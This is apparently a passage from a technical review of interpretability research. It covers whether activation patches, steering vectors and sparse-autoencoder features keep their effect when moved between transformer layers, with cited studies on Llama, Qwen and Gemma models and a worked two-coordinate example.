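Their maps of LLaMA 2 13B also show where transplants fail. Moving Lennon's state back to a high layer never helped, probably because too few layers remained to finish the computation. When they put late states from the word "Imagine" into the Patchscopes prompt, they could almost never decode Lennon unless they inserted the state after the last layer, which is roughly the logit lens. Late states may use a format that most layers can't use. But they are also longer vectors than the states they replace, so each layer's output changes their direction less.

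In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to questions with up to four steps and found the expected order only for two-step questions. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first became decodable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate name became decodable at the subject (layer 5.6). They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention picks out the answer. On this account, back-patching helps by strengthening weak early recall, not by giving a strict sequence of steps more time. Both explanations require early layers to use a state from a late layer.

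### A steering vector at other layers

A whole state carries many features, so a successful transplant doesn't show which of them the network used. Moving a single steering vector is more specific. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues built vectors for seven behaviours, such as telling users what they want to hear. Each vector was the difference between the mean activations for answers that showed the behaviour and for answers that didn't. They took the vectors from layer 13 of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B Chat and added them at other layers, one layer at a time.

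The vectors still worked, and at some earlier layers they worked better than at layer 13. Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the direction is a general representation of the behaviour and not specific to one layer. However, a vector added at layer 8 is also carried forward to layer 13, so it can work even if layers 8 to 12 don't read it.

Around layer 17, the effect dropped steeply. Panickssery and colleagues didn't rescale the vectors to match the stream's growth, but growth alone is unlikely to explain the drop. If the stream grew by 5% per layer, the vector's share of the state would fall by only 18% between layers 13 and 17. A sudden change of format doesn't fit well either, because the behaviours' native directions changed more slowly in the second half of the model. Native vectors also worked best around layer 13. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model has already used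 the relevant information by then, which may be the best explanation.

*Line of Sight* (2025) found clearer evidence of this in a model that takes images as well as text. Steering at the image tokens had less effect in deeper layers. Setting the whole residual stream to zero at those tokens destroyed the coherence of the model's answers in the early layers, but hardly affected it after layer 12. By then, the text positions had apparently already received the image information used in the answer, so no vector at an image token could have much effect, however well it matched the layer's format.

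Sinii and colleagues asked whether a steering vector trained at an early layer turns into one trained at a later layer as it passes through the network. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector at a time, each at a different layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to improve the model's answers to maths problems. The vectors gave similar gains at most layers. They then added each vector and measured how it changed the states at later layers.

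One layer later, the change pointed in much the same direction for every token, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to the average change. The cosine fell with depth but stayed above 0.3. Yet the change was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. Sinii and colleagues tested whether perpendicular directions were interchangeable by training new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither worked as well as the original. They conclude that steering works through different mechanisms at different layers.

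In the final states, however, the average changes caused by vectors from all layers but the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, or angles of at most 41 degrees. Vectors that look unrelated where they enter the network can therefore end up with similar effects, as they might after a change of coordinates. The change caused by the last layer's vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. That vector mainly made the answer more likely to start with "To", and adding "To" to the prompt gave about 75% of the same gain.

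Sinii and colleagues didn't add one layer's vector at another layer, so we don't know how much of its effect it would lose. A risk-taking vector moved by two layers has a cosine of about 0.5 with the new layer's own vector. If only the component along that layer's own vector matters, the moved vector should have half the effect at equal length. Doubling its length should restore the full effect, but its perpendicular component would then be 1.73 times as long as the layer's own vector, which could do damage. If a layer's own vector has no effect at any strength, the layers that could use it probably come earlier in the network.

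### Tracing latents and switching them off

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, combined matching with interventions on Gemma 2 2B. They start with a latent in the stream after some layer and look for its source. Let f be its decoder direction, and let P be one of three places: the stream before the layer, the attention output or the MLP output. Each place has its own SAE, with decoder directions d_k. The score for a place is the best match there:

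s(P) = max_k f·d_k.

If only the earlier stream has a high score, the layer probably passed the feature on. If only attention or the MLP does, the feature is probably new. If both the stream and a component have high scores, that suggests the layer processed an existing feature.

Laptev and colleagues then checked which matched latents were active at the same time as the target. The scores generally agreed with the activations, but the largest group of targets had no active match. After about layer 18, fewer targets came from the MLP and more from the earlier stream, so the last layers seem to add fewer new features.

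Repeating the match layer by layer gives a "flow graph", which can be no more reliable than its weakest match. One graph traces a latent for particle physics back from layer 24. At layer 7, the best match in the MLP concerns datasets and measurements, with a cosine of 0.82, while the best match in the earlier stream concerns dark matter, with a cosine of only 0.3.

Laptev and colleagues tested the links by removing a matched latent's contribution at layers 6, 12 and 18 and measuring the relative drop in the target's activation, 1 − z_new/z_old. A fall from 8 to 2 gives 0.75. Removing the best match switched off the target considerably more often than removing one of the five best at random.

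Part of this result follows from addition, because the stream carries the old vector into the next layer's state, where the target's encoder usually responds to a similar direction. Removing the vector will therefore often switch off the target even if the layer in between did not use it. The cases with active matches in both the stream and the MLP are more informative. In these cases, removing the match from the stream often also switched off the match in the MLP's output, which is evidence that the MLP used the old feature.

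Switching off the target usually required removing all its matches. Many targets stayed active even with no active match, so the method had missed some of their causes.

Laptev and colleagues also used flow graphs for steering. They suppressed latents for scientific concepts while the model continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. Suppressing linked latents in every layer up to a chosen one gave a better balance between avoiding the topic and staying coherent than editing a single layer did. When they promoted topics such as weddings, editing several layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent.

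These steering results are useful in practice but are weak evidence that the linked latents are one feature. Editing more layers means changing more latents, and the researchers chose latents partly by their meaning. A fairer comparison would edit the same number of unlinked latents on the same topic, at the same layers and strengths.

### The two-coordinate example

Suppose a later component reads along the direction (1, 0.55). We edit a neutral prompt, where the state is (0, 0) and the earlier sentence contains no evidence for the concept. The native edit adds (1, 0.55) after the layer and produces a reading of 1.14. The table gives the other readings as fractions of 1.14.

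| Edit | Original network | Variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add (1, 0.55) after the layer | 100% | 100% |
| Add (1, 0) after the layer | 77% | 77% |
| Add (1, 0) before the layer | 100% | 77% |
| Add (1, 0.55) before the layer | 123% | 100% |

Moving the early direction to the later layer gives 77% in both networks. The later component can partly read the old format, but this doesn't show whether the layer in between ever used the first coordinate.

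Moving the late direction back works perfectly in the variant, even though the layer doesn't read it, because the stream carries it to the later component. In the original network, the same edit overshoots because the layer adds another 0.55. This overshoot is the evidence that the layer used what it received, and counting only successful edits would miss it.

A failure can be just as misleading. If the only component that reads along (1, 0.55) comes immediately after the layer, adding that exact vector at a later layer does nothing in either network. If there is a similar component 20 layers later, the stream there may be 2.65 times as long, so normalisation would cut the reading to 38% of its earlier value. A component with a threshold might then not respond until we rescale the vector.
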